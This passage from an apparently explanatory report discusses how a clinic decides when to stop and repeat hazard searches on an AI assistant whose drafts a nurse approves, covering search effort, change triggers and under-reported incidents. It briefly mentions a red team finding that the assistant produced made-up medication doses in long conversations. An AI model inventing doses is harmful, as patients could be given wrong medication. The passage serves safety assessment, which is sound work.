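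DOE also allows a team to take no action on a severe accident if it is unlikely enough. That is reasonable for a steel tank with decades of records, but much riskier for a learned model, whose failure rates the clinic has measured on a few hundred messages at most.

For losses that involve death or serious injury, the clinic could keep searching until two separate groups, using different methods, have examined each loss and the latest search has found nothing that changes a severe entry. By this rule, it can't stop yet, because the red team found T3, the dose from the patient's sister, in its last hour, and the estimate for made-up doses then rose more than tenfold. A second session would take 24 person-hours and should focus on long conversations.

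If the second session finds nothing, the clinic will be more confident, but not certain, that no serious problem of this kind remains. Suppose there is a 40% chance that one remains, and each session has a 50% chance of finding it. One empty session lowers the chance that it remains to 25%, and two lower it to 14%. Whether 14% is acceptable depends on what protects the patient if the problem appears, which here is a nurse who reads the draft.

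The same rule leads to different amounts of work for different systems. For an assistant that only answers questions about opening hours, the worst likely outcome is a wasted journey. Four people could run a SWIFT session in an afternoon and one could write it up the next day, taking about 24 person-hours in total. If the clinic wanted its assistant to send replies without a nurse's approval, 168 hours would not be enough. Adding a second STPA and HAZOP by outsiders, the write-up, and another red team would bring the total to about 280 hours. The clinic could probably save money by keeping the nurse's approval instead.

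### When to search again

A decision to stop applies only to the system the team examined. In MITRE's pilot with the healthcare robot, the team could have stopped once it had added safeguards against the two main hazards. Instead, Robbins and colleagues repeated the process on the completed robot, listed 58 risks, and tested them offline, in simulation, on the robot and with human participants. They concluded that the safeguards were adequate but identified components that could be improved. They do not report how many of the 58 risks were new or how long the second pass took. The pilot is therefore good evidence that a team should search again after adding safeguards, but not of how much a second pass usually finds.

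An assurance plan should state in advance which changes require a new search. Robbins and colleagues include this in the plan's section on managing changes. For the robot, they planned a review and automatic tests before any change, with further evaluation if necessary. The clinic can match the work to the change. If the model company releases four versions a year, repeating the full search each time would take 672 person-hours, about a third of a full-time job. The clinic could instead rerun the tests that the register links to S4 and spend two hours with the technician and a nurse on what else might have changed, which would take perhaps 20 person-hours per version in total.

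Other changes require more analysis as well as a rerun of the tests. If the clinic lets the assistant renew prescriptions, this adds a control action and a data flow, so both the STPA and the HAZOP need new rows.

DOE requires a new analysis at least every five years, even if nothing seems to have changed. That interval suits a chemical plant, but it is far too long for software that another company can replace overnight. For the clinic, a year would be a sensible maximum between reviews, because small changes in staff, patients and habits add up without setting off any of the other triggers.

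The clinic should not rely on incident reports to decide when to search again. Heideveld‐Chevalking and colleagues describe a study of 211 operations in which observers recorded 65 deviations per 100 cases, while staff reported seven per 100 on handwritten cards and one per 100 in the electronic system. If the clinic's staff report problems at similar rates, a month with few reports is weak evidence that few problems occurred. Every few months, somebody should sit beside a nurse for a morning and write down each draft she corrects, each rating she changes, and each patient she phones because she doesn't trust what the screen shows.
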